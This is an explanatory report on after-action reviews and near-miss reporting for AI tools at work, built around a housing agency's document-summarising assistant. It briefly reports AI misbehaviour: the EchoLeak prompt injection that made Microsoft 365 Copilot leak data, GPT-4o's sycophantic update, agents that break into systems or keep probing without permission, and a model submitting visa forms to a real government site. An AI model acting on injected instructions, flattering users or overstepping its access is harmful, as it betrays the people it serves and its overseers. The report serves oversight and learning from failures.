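Evidence from other workplaces is thin. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* says there was no known systematic research on whether reviews improve preparedness for emergencies. It cites a survey of 67 fire crews in which more frequent reviews were associated with a stronger perceived safety climate, but that result reflects the crews' beliefs, not their number of injuries.

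### What changes when AI did part of the work

When a group reviews a model's mistake, it needs records and tests instead of the model's own explanation. A soldier who took a wrong turn can tell the review what he saw, but if a caseworker asks a model why it left out a doctor's note, its explanation may have little to do with how it wrote the draft. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that even the reasoning some models write out before they answer doesn't always match the process behind the answer.

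A single test can mislead, because drafts of the same file vary. Suppose the assistant omits a particular typed note in 40% of its attempts. A coordinator who reruns the file once has a 60% chance of getting a draft that includes the note, and may conclude that the caseworker made a mistake. If she runs it five times, the chance that every draft includes the note is about 8%. She also has to use the model version that wrote the original draft, which the vendor may no longer offer.

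Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and databases, though much of it also suits an office assistant. They sort causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** are part of the AI system wherever it is used, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, including unclear requests, unavailable tools and missing or misleading information.
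- **Cognitive errors** are observable mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking a document or misjudging its importance. The term doesn't imply that the system has a mind like a person's.

One fault can involve several kinds. In one of their examples, a customer service agent usually gives good advice based on a customer's past orders. When a request limit blocks access to those orders, it gives generic advice instead. A reviewer who sees only the advice might blame the model. The agency's scanned letters, which never reach the model, are a similar case.

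Ezell and colleagues also list the information that investigators need to tell such causes apart. The table applies it to one faulty summary.

| Information | What it could reveal | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text sent to the model | Whether the doctor's letter arrived | Vendor |
| Standing instructions and the caseworker's request | Whether something told the model to be brief | Vendor and agency |
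| Original draft and approved summary | What the model omitted and the caseworker restored | Vendor and agency |
| Written reasoning, if the model produced any | Whether the model considered the letter and left it out | Vendor or the model's provider |
| Model version, settings and change log | Whether the fault began with an update | Vendor and the model's provider |
| Errors in connected tools | Whether an attachment failed to load | Vendor |

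The agency can't fill in most of these rows alone, and public information is often not enough either. Ezell and colleagues show this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories showed that the surrounding software hadn't stopped this, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognized that they weren't the user's and obeyed them anyway.

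AI providers may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they kept nothing. A housing agency that handles medical letters might well want such an agreement. It would then have to keep its own copies of the original drafts and the text sent to the model, with restricted access, or its reviewers would have little to examine.

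### What AI providers found in their own failures

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several reviews of periods when their products got worse without breaking down. The companies chose what to disclose, but the reviews describe in unusual detail how subtle faults get past people looking for problems.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The update reached all users on April 25. It had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update. Two days later, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear.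 OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers and committed to blocking future launches on qualitative evidence, even when the metrics look good. This is probably right, but hindsight makes the testers' warning look stronger than it was. Testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they object to half of all updates, their objections are little help in deciding which ones to stop. OpenAI could judge such warnings better if it recorded each tester's opinion before every launch and compared them with what happened later.

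The episode also suggests that some kinds of user feedback are more useful than others. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it thinks they helped make the model more flattering. Users who enjoy being agreed with may give a thumbs-up to behavior that a careful reader would complain about. Descriptions of specific bad answers were more useful in the reviews that followed.

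In September 2025, Anthropic reported three infrastructure faults that had made its Claude models give worse answers. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted text as the model produced it, and the third came from a flaw in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. One of the problems lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Internal checks missed the faults at first, and Anthropic identified them only after many users complained, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported.

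The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Average scores can also hide this kind of problem. If a fault ruins 1% of answers from a model that normally gets 80% right, the score falls only to 79.2%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. If the company tests only on unaffected servers, the score won't change at all. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. InfoQ quoted the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and was relying on more evaluations instead.

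OpenAI's next published review, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), began with user complaints that Codex, the company's coding agent, had got worse. The team saw no immediate sign of this in its own use or in its main product metrics, but it assigned engineers to investigate full-time. It also improved the feedback command so that it could trace a complaint to the exact conversation and hardware, and moved OpenAI's own staff to the same setup as outside users.

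The team investigating complaints about Codex found several small faults but no single large one. The faults included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. The team also checked and rejected other explanations, such as two extra newline characters in the requests. Users had complained that Codex was getting slower. Its measured delays had improved over time, but in some of the sessions users reported, the agent was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The complaints were often good evidence that a problem existed but were less reliable about its cause.

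Even this investigation missed a fault introduced by a release on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The release stripped settings from the programs that Codex started, which could make them run far more slowly without a clear error. Fitch, a Codex user, traced the fault to that release and reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with steps to reproduce it. The team accepted a fix the next day.

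A similar pattern appeared in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three changes made in March and April:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed the change on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
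- On April 16, it told the model to keep its text short, which hurt the quality of its code. It removed the instruction on April 20.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. An unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display hid it in most sessions. The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic said that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Some users were still angry, and Fortune (2026) reported complaints that the company had "gaslit" them before it acknowledged the problem.

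The September faults were in the systems that run the models, whereas the 2026 faults were in a product built on top of them, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic ignored its lessons from September. But in April Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, a precaution much like the one OpenAI had taken six months earlier. Other failures take longer to discover. In October 2026, Anthropic reviewed unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, some of which it had found only after a considerable delay.

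A deployer can use these reviews when it conducts its own. If the agency's omissions suddenly rise, the coordinator should compare the dates with the provider's incident log before she retrains any caseworkers. She should also check which products an incident affected, since the September 2025 faults reached Anthropic's API, the service that other companies build on, but the 2026 faults did not. An empty log doesn't rule out a change. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

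### Deciding when to hold a review

A training exercise ends at a known time. Quiet underperformance offers no such occasion, so an organization has to create one. The housing agency could hold a review:

- on the last Thursday of each month;
- two weeks after any change to the model version, the assistant's instructions or the file transfer;
- when caseworkers insert medical notes twice as often as in the previous month;
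- when any caseworker asks for one.

Of these triggers, the agency most needs the fixed date, though it may look the least sophisticated. The assistant has skipped scanned letters since it was deployed, so no update or rising count has prompted a review. A caseworker could request one, but the caseworkers have grown used to the fault, so it will probably go unexamined until a scheduled review.

At each monthly review, the group could examine ten drafts chosen at random. If 22.5% of drafts lack a medical note, as in the sample of 40, ten drafts will include at least one omission about 92% of the time. If only 2% lack one, the chance is about 18%. The monthly sample can therefore find common faults, but the agency would need automatic comparisons or staff reports to find rare ones.

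A monthly meeting risks becoming a ritual. Even in the Army, leaders often rush the review and discuss only what could have gone better, according to *A Team Training Field Research Study*. A half-hour meeting of six people takes three hours of staff time, and the coordinator needs another hour and a half to compare ten drafts with their files. Together, that is 4.5 of the 25 hours the assistant saves each month. The review is worth the time if it shortens the average recheck by about half a minute, or if it prevents a delay that matters to a sick tenant. If three reviews in a row change nothing, the agency could hold them quarterly and return to monthly reviews when the vendor changes the model.

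### One review at the housing agency

In October, a caseworker records the missing warning about mold. Nobody else reports anything, and the month-end review happens only because it was already scheduled. The AI tools coordinator has picked ten of the month's 500 summaries at random and brings the source file, original draft and approved version of each. A caseworker leads the discussion, because the manager who championed the assistant would find it hard to be neutral.

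**What was supposed to happen?** The group reads the contract and the purchase request instead of relying on memory. Both mention saving 12 minutes per summary but not medical notes. This surprises the repairs manager, who had assumed that a summary would contain anything relevant to a tenant's health. The group writes her assumption down as a requirement.

**What happened?** Two of the ten drafts lacked a medical note. The caseworker restored one, which was typed. The other was a scanned letter about a child's asthma that nobody opened, and the family's damp bedroom is still in the ordinary repair queue. The discussion stops while the repairs manager moves the repair up the queue, which she can do without knowing why the note was missing.

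The omission looks obvious once people have seen the letter, and somebody is bound to wonder why the caseworker missed it. The coordinator had expected this, so before she showed anyone the letter, she passed around the draft with the list of attachments and asked who would have approved it. Four of the five others said they would. The draft read well, and the letter was the nineteenth of 26 attachments, under a file name made up of numbers. Her test can't remove hindsight completely, since people read more suspiciously at a review than on a busy afternoon, but it makes carelessness a much less convincing explanation.

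The coordinator had also rerun each file five times on the same model version. The typed note was missing from two of its five drafts, and the scanned letter was missing from all five of its drafts. This suggests that the faults have different causes, but a model could also leave out the same letter five times in a row. She asked the vendor for the log of what the software sent to the model, and the log confirms that the scanned letter never reached the model. If the agency held reviews only every six months, the vendor might already have deleted the log.

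**What went well?** One caseworker opens the attachments before she reads the draft. Her colleagues read the draft first and then check what it says against the attachments, which makes omissions harder to notice. Two of the ten summaries were hers, and both were complete, but two are too few to prove that her method is better. Two colleagues agree to try it for a month, and the coordinator will compare their omissions and checking times with everyone else's.

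**What should change?** The group rejects "be more careful with medical notes", because nobody could check whether anyone had done it, and agrees on two actions instead. By November 6, the coordinator will add a step to the approval form requiring caseworkers to open every medical attachment. She will also have 40 random drafts checked to see how common each fault is, and will send the results to the vendor with a request to fix the file transfer. She adds both actions to the failure record that the caseworker started.

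Organizations often write down lessons like these and never apply them. The November review therefore checks October's two actions before anyone looks at new drafts. The form has changed, but the vendor hasn't replied, so the manager agrees to raise the file transfer in the license renewal talks. The coordinator then checks ten new approved summaries against their files. If one still lacks a scanned letter, the group has to find out why. If the caseworker skipped the new step, the form may require more time than caseworkers have. If the caseworker opened the letter but overlooked the warning, the agency needs a better check than opening a file.

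## Near misses and what reports of them can show

If a fault affects one summary in fifty, a monthly review of ten drafts will usually miss it. But the caseworkers handle all 500 summaries between them, and one of them may well notice the fault. That caseworker can then tell everyone else by filing a near-miss report.

### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is easy to confuse with three other things.

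| Term | Meaning | Example at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | The software skips scanned letters, even in a month when no file contains one |
| Harmless error | A mistake with no realistic way of hurting anyone | The draft misspells the name of a tenant's cat |
| Near miss | An error that could have done harm but didn't | The draft omits the mold warning, and a caseworker restores it |
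| Incident | An event that did harm | The repair comes six weeks late, and the tenant's lung disease gets worse |

The boundary between a harmless error and a near miss is blurry, because almost any mistake could, with enough bad luck, hurt someone. One way to judge an error is by how much else would have had to go differently for it to cause harm. The missing mold warning could have caused harm if the caseworker had simply been busier, whereas the error in the cat's name could not plausibly have delayed a repair.

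Hospitals often use a narrower definition. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) follows international patient-safety categories, in which an error that never reached the patient is a near miss and one that reached the patient without hurting them is a "no-harm incident". Recording the distinction is useful because an error that got past every check is a worse sign than one that a check stopped.

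As'ad also asks hospitals to record whether a person, an alarm, the patient or chance revealed the error. For office work with AI, "a person" is too broad a category, because it doesn't separate errors caught by a required check from errors caught because someone happened to remember something.

### The false authorities in the High Court

A case in London shows how hard it can be to say what caught an error. The facts come from the High Court's judgment of July 8, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026). Romania wanted two people returned to serve short prison sentences, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, acted for the Romanian courts. Its submissions relied partly on two earlier cases that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. The CPS later said the citations had probably come from AI.

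| Date | What happened | Did anyone catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2025 | A CPS lawyer reviewed the document that cited the cases | No |
| June 12, 2025 | A junior barrister repeated the citations in a second document | No |
| September 18, 2025 | A judge allowed the appeals to go ahead, with the documents before the court | No |
| By February 2, 2026 | The junior barrister couldn't find the cases and told the CPS | Yes |
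| February 3, 2026 | The other side's lawyers couldn't find them either and emailed the CPS | Yes |

The hearing took place on February 10. The judge found that the false cases had affected neither the argument nor his decision, and he accepted that nobody had meant to mislead the court. The episode is therefore a near miss in the broad sense, though by As'ad's categories it is closer to a no-harm incident, because the documents had reached the court. It isn't a clean example of a sub-threshold failure, since lawyers have professional duties to correct what they have told a court. It would have been a clean example if the CPS lawyer had spotted the false cases before filing.

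The lawyer's review in June 2025 should have caught the error but didn't. Ordinary preparation for a hearing caught it eight months later. Such preparation is more reliable than luck, because lawyers have a strong reason to look up cases cited against their clients. But nobody designed it to catch invented cases, and it could easily fail where the other side has no lawyer. Repetition also makes such errors harder to catch. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes the barrister Matthew Lee, who warned that later readers may assume somebody has checked a case because it has appeared more than once.

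The CPS's first account of who had caught the error was wrong. In March 2026 it told the court that its own barristers hadn't noticed the error until the other side raised it, and the judge repeated this in his draft judgment. The CPS corrected the account on June 9. An organization that is wrong about who caught an error may strengthen the wrong check.

The CPS reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problem. If those cases were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%. A 2026 essay on Apolitical, a network for public servants, calls the response proportionate but points out that one lawyer's files can't show whether colleagues are using the same workflow. The CPS also reviewed its internal processes and circulated the lessons, but the judgment doesn't describe any new check that would catch an invented case before filing.

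### Does reporting small failures prevent large ones?

The argument for reporting near misses has four steps:

1. Small failures and serious ones have the same causes.
2. Small failures are much more common, so they offer more chances to learn.
3. Reports reveal the causes.
4. Organizations then fix the causes, and less harm follows.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. *Secret is safe*, from the American pilots' association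 AOPA, adds that the airline, United, had reported the event and that the aviation regulator said it didn't know what to do with the information.

The near miss and the crash had the same cause. But people remember the near miss because the crash followed it, and one such pair can't show how often near misses predict disasters.

**Are small failures more common?** In the classic estimate, from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American insurance engineer H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant and one of Heinrich's best-known critics, objected that nobody can check the numbers because the underlying records are not available. He also rejected many safety managers' inference that reducing small accidents reduces serious ones in proportion.

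We hardly need Heinrich to see that minor AI failures at work far outnumber serious ones. The housing agency's assistant left a medical note out of 9 of 40 drafts, and very few such omissions put anyone in the hospital. But the agency has no reason to apply Heinrich's ratio and expect one serious injury for every 300 missing notes. The true number will depend on what the notes say.

Whether near misses and serious accidents share causes is a separate question from their ratio, as Wright and van der Schaaf pointed out in a 2004 study of British railways. They compared the causes of near misses, of events that damaged equipment, and of events that injured or killed people. Only 3 of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions. This is qualified support for common causes, though failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998)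 found that in Finnish construction, years with fewer accidents overall tended to have more deaths. Companies may have reported fewer minor accidents in those years, since a death is much harder to leave out of the records. But if the pattern is real, the minor accidents and the deaths had largely different causes.

The housing agency could make the same mistake. Three of its nine omissions were typed notes and six were scanned letters. If urgent warnings from doctors nearly always arrive as scans, fixing only the typed notes would cut the agency's omissions by a third but prevent almost none of the serious harm. The agency should therefore compare the causes of its worst near misses with those of the rest before assuming they match.

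Reports reveal some causes better than others. A pilot can often explain why they misheard an instruction, but a caseworker who notices that a letter is missing usually doesn't know why. Reports on AI therefore tend to describe symptoms, and finding the cause requires an after-action review with reruns and logs.

The evidence is weakest on whether organizations act on reports and whether harm then falls. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in health care and found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change procedures, but little evidence of better outcomes for patients. As'ad cites reviews in which only a minority of reported incidents led to lasting changes in the system. Even in aviation, NASA credits reports with helping to bring about important rules, such as the 1981 ban on nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical phases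 of flight, but says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, which makes the effect of reporting hard to isolate.

Near-miss reporting is probably still worthwhile for an organization that can act on what it learns, because a report takes minutes to write and may reveal a fault that no one else has seen. The evidence doesn't suggest that buying a reporting system will reduce harm by itself.

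### How aviation's reporting system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another organization, because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses. Since April 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds.

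The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a form online or by mail. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA looks for crimes and accidents. It passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
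3. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent danger, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
4. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
5. NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
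6. It deletes names, companies and exact times, adds the finished record to a public database, and destroys the original.

Published reports usually replace the airport's name with "ZZZ", which has become a joke among pilots about the busiest airport in the country.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA will not use a report as evidence against them, apart from reports of crimes and accidents. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their license if four conditions hold:

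- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence or qualifications;
- the FAA has found no violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip matters here because it proves that the pilot reported on time. The protection is narrower than "immunity", the word pilots often use for it. A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose, or for the second time in five years, can still lose a license.

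The CircleID essay *Safe for Whom?* includes a typical report. Gabriel Accascina, a licensed pilot who wrote the essay, once flew through a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around a major airport, without clearance. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". No harm resulted, but the same kind of overlap could mislead another pilot in more dangerous conditions.

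NASA publishes the database, a monthly newsletter and occasional studies. It has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023, it warned Los Angeles airport about confusing markings on a taxiway. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, but it still agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

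### Shrishak's proposal to do the same for AI

In *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI that would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, like aviation's. He argued that catalogs of AI incidents depend on the media and so do little to prevent the incidents they list, and that developers, designers and deployers should instead have incentives to share near misses.

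Several American proposals have taken up the idea. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists suggested a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case and recommends a form that requires as little information as possible but accepts as much as people want to give. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the aviation system as an example of confidential reporting.

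In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) still found no widely adopted framework for sharing AI failures in confidence. It presented a draft framework, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), by members of an alliance that includes Nvidia and Cisco. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report AI systems that break into other organizations' computers, leak confidential information, or keep probing a target after their operator suspects they have no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Members would have four business days to submit an initial confidential report.

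SAFE only loosely resembles the NASA system to which its supporters compare it. An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE would let experts examine an AI agent's logs as investigators examine a flight recorder. NASA, by contrast, doesn't verify the reports it receives, and it passes accidents to other agencies. The draft also offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, whereas pilots report partly to avoid a penalty. Accascina objects that SAFE has no neutral public body in NASA's role, and that lessons might stay among SAFE's members. He proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default.

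Confidential reporting can be compulsory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation law, which covers both compulsory and voluntary reports, removes names from them, and protects people who make honest mistakes (a "just culture"). The paper suggests a similar approach for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes a related argument by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who would separate AI incident reporting from liability and have independent authorities investigate.

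An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting to cover AI agents and openly available models as well.

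None of these plans is aimed at office work that goes slightly wrong. A caseworker who notices that a doctor's note is missing would have nothing to report to SAFE, because there was no security failure. For now, the agency has to collect reports of its own near misses.

### Why more reports can mean fewer errors

Suppose that 40 of the assistant's omissions in one month could have delayed an urgent repair, and that caseworkers report 10% of them, so the coordinator receives 4 reports. Six months later, the vendor has improved the product and the agency has made reporting easier. There are now 25 such omissions a month, and caseworkers report 40% of them.

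| | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| After | 25 | 40% | 10 |

Reports have risen by 150% while near misses have fallen by 37.5%. The assistant has improved, but a manager who sees only the last column would conclude that it is getting much worse, and might punish the vendor or ask the caseworkers what they are doing wrong.

Reporting is uneven in aviation too. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) includes the agency's standard warning that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. Near collisions may seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there know more about the reporting system. The count is a minimum, so if 881 crews report leaving their assigned track, it happened at least 881 times. NASA considers the written accounts more valuable than the totals because they explain how and why an event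 happened.

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because the totals alone don't show what caused it. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a similar program for charter operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June and lists several possible explanations, including calmer weather, better safety and less willingness to report. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats the year's decline as an encouraging sign but says the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue".

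Monthly counts also vary by chance. If nothing at the agency had changed and 14 reports arrived over two months, they would split between the months at least as unevenly as 4 and 10 about 18% of the time.

As'ad proposes a framework for such data, called NM³, which a hospital would adopt in three stages. The last column applies it to the housing agency.

| Level | What the hospital measures | Equivalent at the agency |
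|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near misses per 1,000 patient-days, and the ratio of reported near misses to reported harm | Reports per 500 summaries |
| 2 | Rates for each type of work, such as near misses per 10,000 doses in the pharmacy | Reports per 100 files with scanned letters |
| 3 | How bad each event could have been, whether reports led to changes, and how these figures compare with harm and staff surveys | More weight for errors that could delay urgent repairs, and a check after six months that the approval form still has its new step |

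The framework uses control charts to plot the rates and show how much a figure varies by chance. If the agency averages 6 reports a month, the usual limits run from 0 to about 13, so a month with 10 is within the range expected by chance. When reports arrive in bursts, for instance after a training session, the limits have to be wider.

As'ad built NM³ from published research and illustrated it with invented data, so there is no evidence yet that it helps hospitals make better decisions. Some of its measures could also mislead. Its severity index adds up scores from 1 to 4, so four trivial errors count as much as one potential catastrophe. Its "learning yield" divides the number of changes made within 90 days by the number of near misses. If one repair to the file transfer resolved 30 reports, the yield would be only about 3%, and the repair would look like a failure.

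A larger difficulty is that dividing the number of reports by activity corrects for how much work people did but not for how willing they were to report. In the example above, the agency drafted 500 summaries in both months, so the rate is as misleading as the count. Level 3 is meant to address this by comparing reports with other evidence, and the agency's random checks of drafts already provide good evidence.

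In the sample of 40 drafts, nine (22.5%) lacked a medical note. That suggests about 112 omissions in a month of 500 summaries, though the sample is small and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 190. Caseworkers reported one omission in October, about 1% of the estimated total. Suppose the new approval form makes them open every medical attachment, and they report ten omissions in November. The coordinator can check another 40 original drafts. If about nine again lack a note, the assistant is no worse, and the staff have become better at catching or reporting its errors. If 18 do, the assistant has probably got worse.

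### Overload and blame

If caseworkers reported all 112 omissions and the coordinator spent 15 minutes on each, she would need 28 hours a month, more than the 25 hours the assistant saves. NASA avoids this problem by sorting every report but studying only some in detail, and it has a large staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics for this work.

The agency could ask for full reports only when an error is new or could have seriously hurt someone. One click is enough to report a known fault, and software can count these faults if the agency keeps the original drafts. According to Apolitical, American police agencies that use Axon's Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into police reports, can already keep the AI's first draft for comparison.

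The agency's short form could ask for a few categories and two sentences that don't identify the tenant. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends broad categories instead of written accounts, to protect privacy, but NASA finds the written accounts most useful. One of the categories should be AI, since Veterans Affairs had no AI category and couldn't identify AI-related errors among its reports.

Fear of blame is harder to remove by design. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), England's Divisional Court considered false material from AI tools under its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court. It had good reason to, because a false citation can cause someone else to lose a case. But a lawyer who expects a disciplinary inquiry has a reason to delete the next false citation without telling colleagues, who then can't learn from it.

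As a compromise based on the FAA's conditions, the housing agency could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest slip that they report within ten days. The promise would not cover deliberate deception, such as opening and closing files to fake a review. In a small office, this promise matters more than anonymity, because colleagues will usually guess who wrote a report. It would also help to send reports to someone who doesn't manage the caseworkers, for the same reason that pilots write to NASA instead of the FAA. Some hospital schemes also give reports legal protection, which an agency can't create just by promising it.

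Managers can undo the benefits of near-miss reporting by setting a target for the number of reports. If the agency rewards teams for having few near misses, people will stop reporting them, and if it rewards teams for reporting many, they will send the coordinator a lot of trivial ones.

### When there is no moment to report

A near-miss form records what happened and when. A caseworker who spends 9 minutes rechecking every summary has no event to report, because no particular draft was dangerous and on most days the rechecking finds nothing. Underperformance can therefore continue unreported for years, even in an office where everyone reports near misses conscientiously.

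Reports can capture part of it if the form also accepts conditions. NASA takes reports of hazardous situations as well as events, so a mechanic can report a confusing manual before anyone misreads it. The housing agency could add one question to its monthly review: "What do you regularly do to make the summaries usable that isn't in the instructions?" If several caseworkers answer that they reread whole files, the coordinator has found a workaround that nobody would have reported as a near miss. She still has to time the rereading to learn that it takes 75 hours a month.

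## Passing lessons between organizations

The housing agency's coordinator now knows that the assistant skips scanned letters and that caseworkers spend 75 hours a month rereading files. Other agencies that use the same product probably have the same problem, but they will learn nothing from her failure records unless she sends them a report.

### Why sharing a lesson doesn't pay

Suppose 20 housing agencies use the assistant. A report that strangers can follow takes the coordinator half a day to write, which costs her agency $200. The report is worth $50 to each agency, because the other 19 spend less time discovering the fault and hers has a slightly better chance of getting the vendor to fix it. The total benefit is $1,000, but her agency loses $150 by writing the report.

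If each of the 20 agencies shared one such report, each would spend $200 and receive $1,000 in value. But any of them could save $150 by writing nothing and still reading the other 19 reports. Economists call this free riding, and if every agency did it, there would be no reports to read.

One solution is to show the reports only to agencies that contribute. Each contributor then gets $50 from its own report and $50 from each of the others, so it gains once at least four other agencies contribute. This scheme is hard to start because it isn't worth joining when it has only two or three members, and agencies may submit worthless reports to qualify. Making reports cheaper may be easier. If the coordinator can remove the names from her existing failure record in half an hour, for $25, her agency gains from sharing it even if no other agency does.

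The legal risk of sharing a report can cost an agency as much as writing it. A tenant's lawyer could use the report to show that the agency knew letters were going missing. A 1% chance that this costs the agency $20,000 would raise its expected loss from reporting by $200, from $150 to $350. The agency may also have to release the report to a journalist under a public records law. Housing agencies rarely compete with each other, but a law firm that has found a cheap way to catch invented citations may not want its rivals to have it.

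*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for a lawsuit. Physicians may not act as they say they would, but legal protection seems to matter to them. Protection alone isn't an incentive, though. Even without the risk of a lawsuit, the housing agency would lose $150 on every report.

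### How hospitals, banks and security teams share

American hospitals can send analyses of errors to Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), which study them and advise the hospitals. Banks use an association called ORX to pool data on operational losses, meaning losses from fraud, mistakes and failed systems. Companies warn each other about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), most of which serve a single industry.

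| | PSOs | ORX | ISACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | An organization on a federal list, under contract to the hospital | An association that its member banks own | Usually a nonprofit run for its members |
| What is protected | The hospital's analysis, by federal law | The banks' identities, by anonymization and membership rules | The sender's identity, by membership rules, with some legal protection in the US |
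| Entry threshold | None; near misses and unsafe conditions count | A loss of €20,000 | None; a failed attack counts |
| What members get back | Analysis, advice and training | Combined loss data without names | Warnings, often within hours |
| Would a skipped letter qualify? | Yes, at a hospital | Only if it led to a large enough loss | No, unless an attacker caused it |

Congress created PSOs in 2005. Under the law, as it appears in the United States Code's *Patient Safety Improvement* (2011), an analysis that a hospital prepares for its PSO and sends to it is privileged. A patient's lawyer can't subpoena it or use it as evidence in a civil case, and a journalist can't get it through a freedom of information request. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses a report that identifies people or hospitals faces a fine.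 In 2023, HHS, the US health department, set the maximum at $14,960 per violation.

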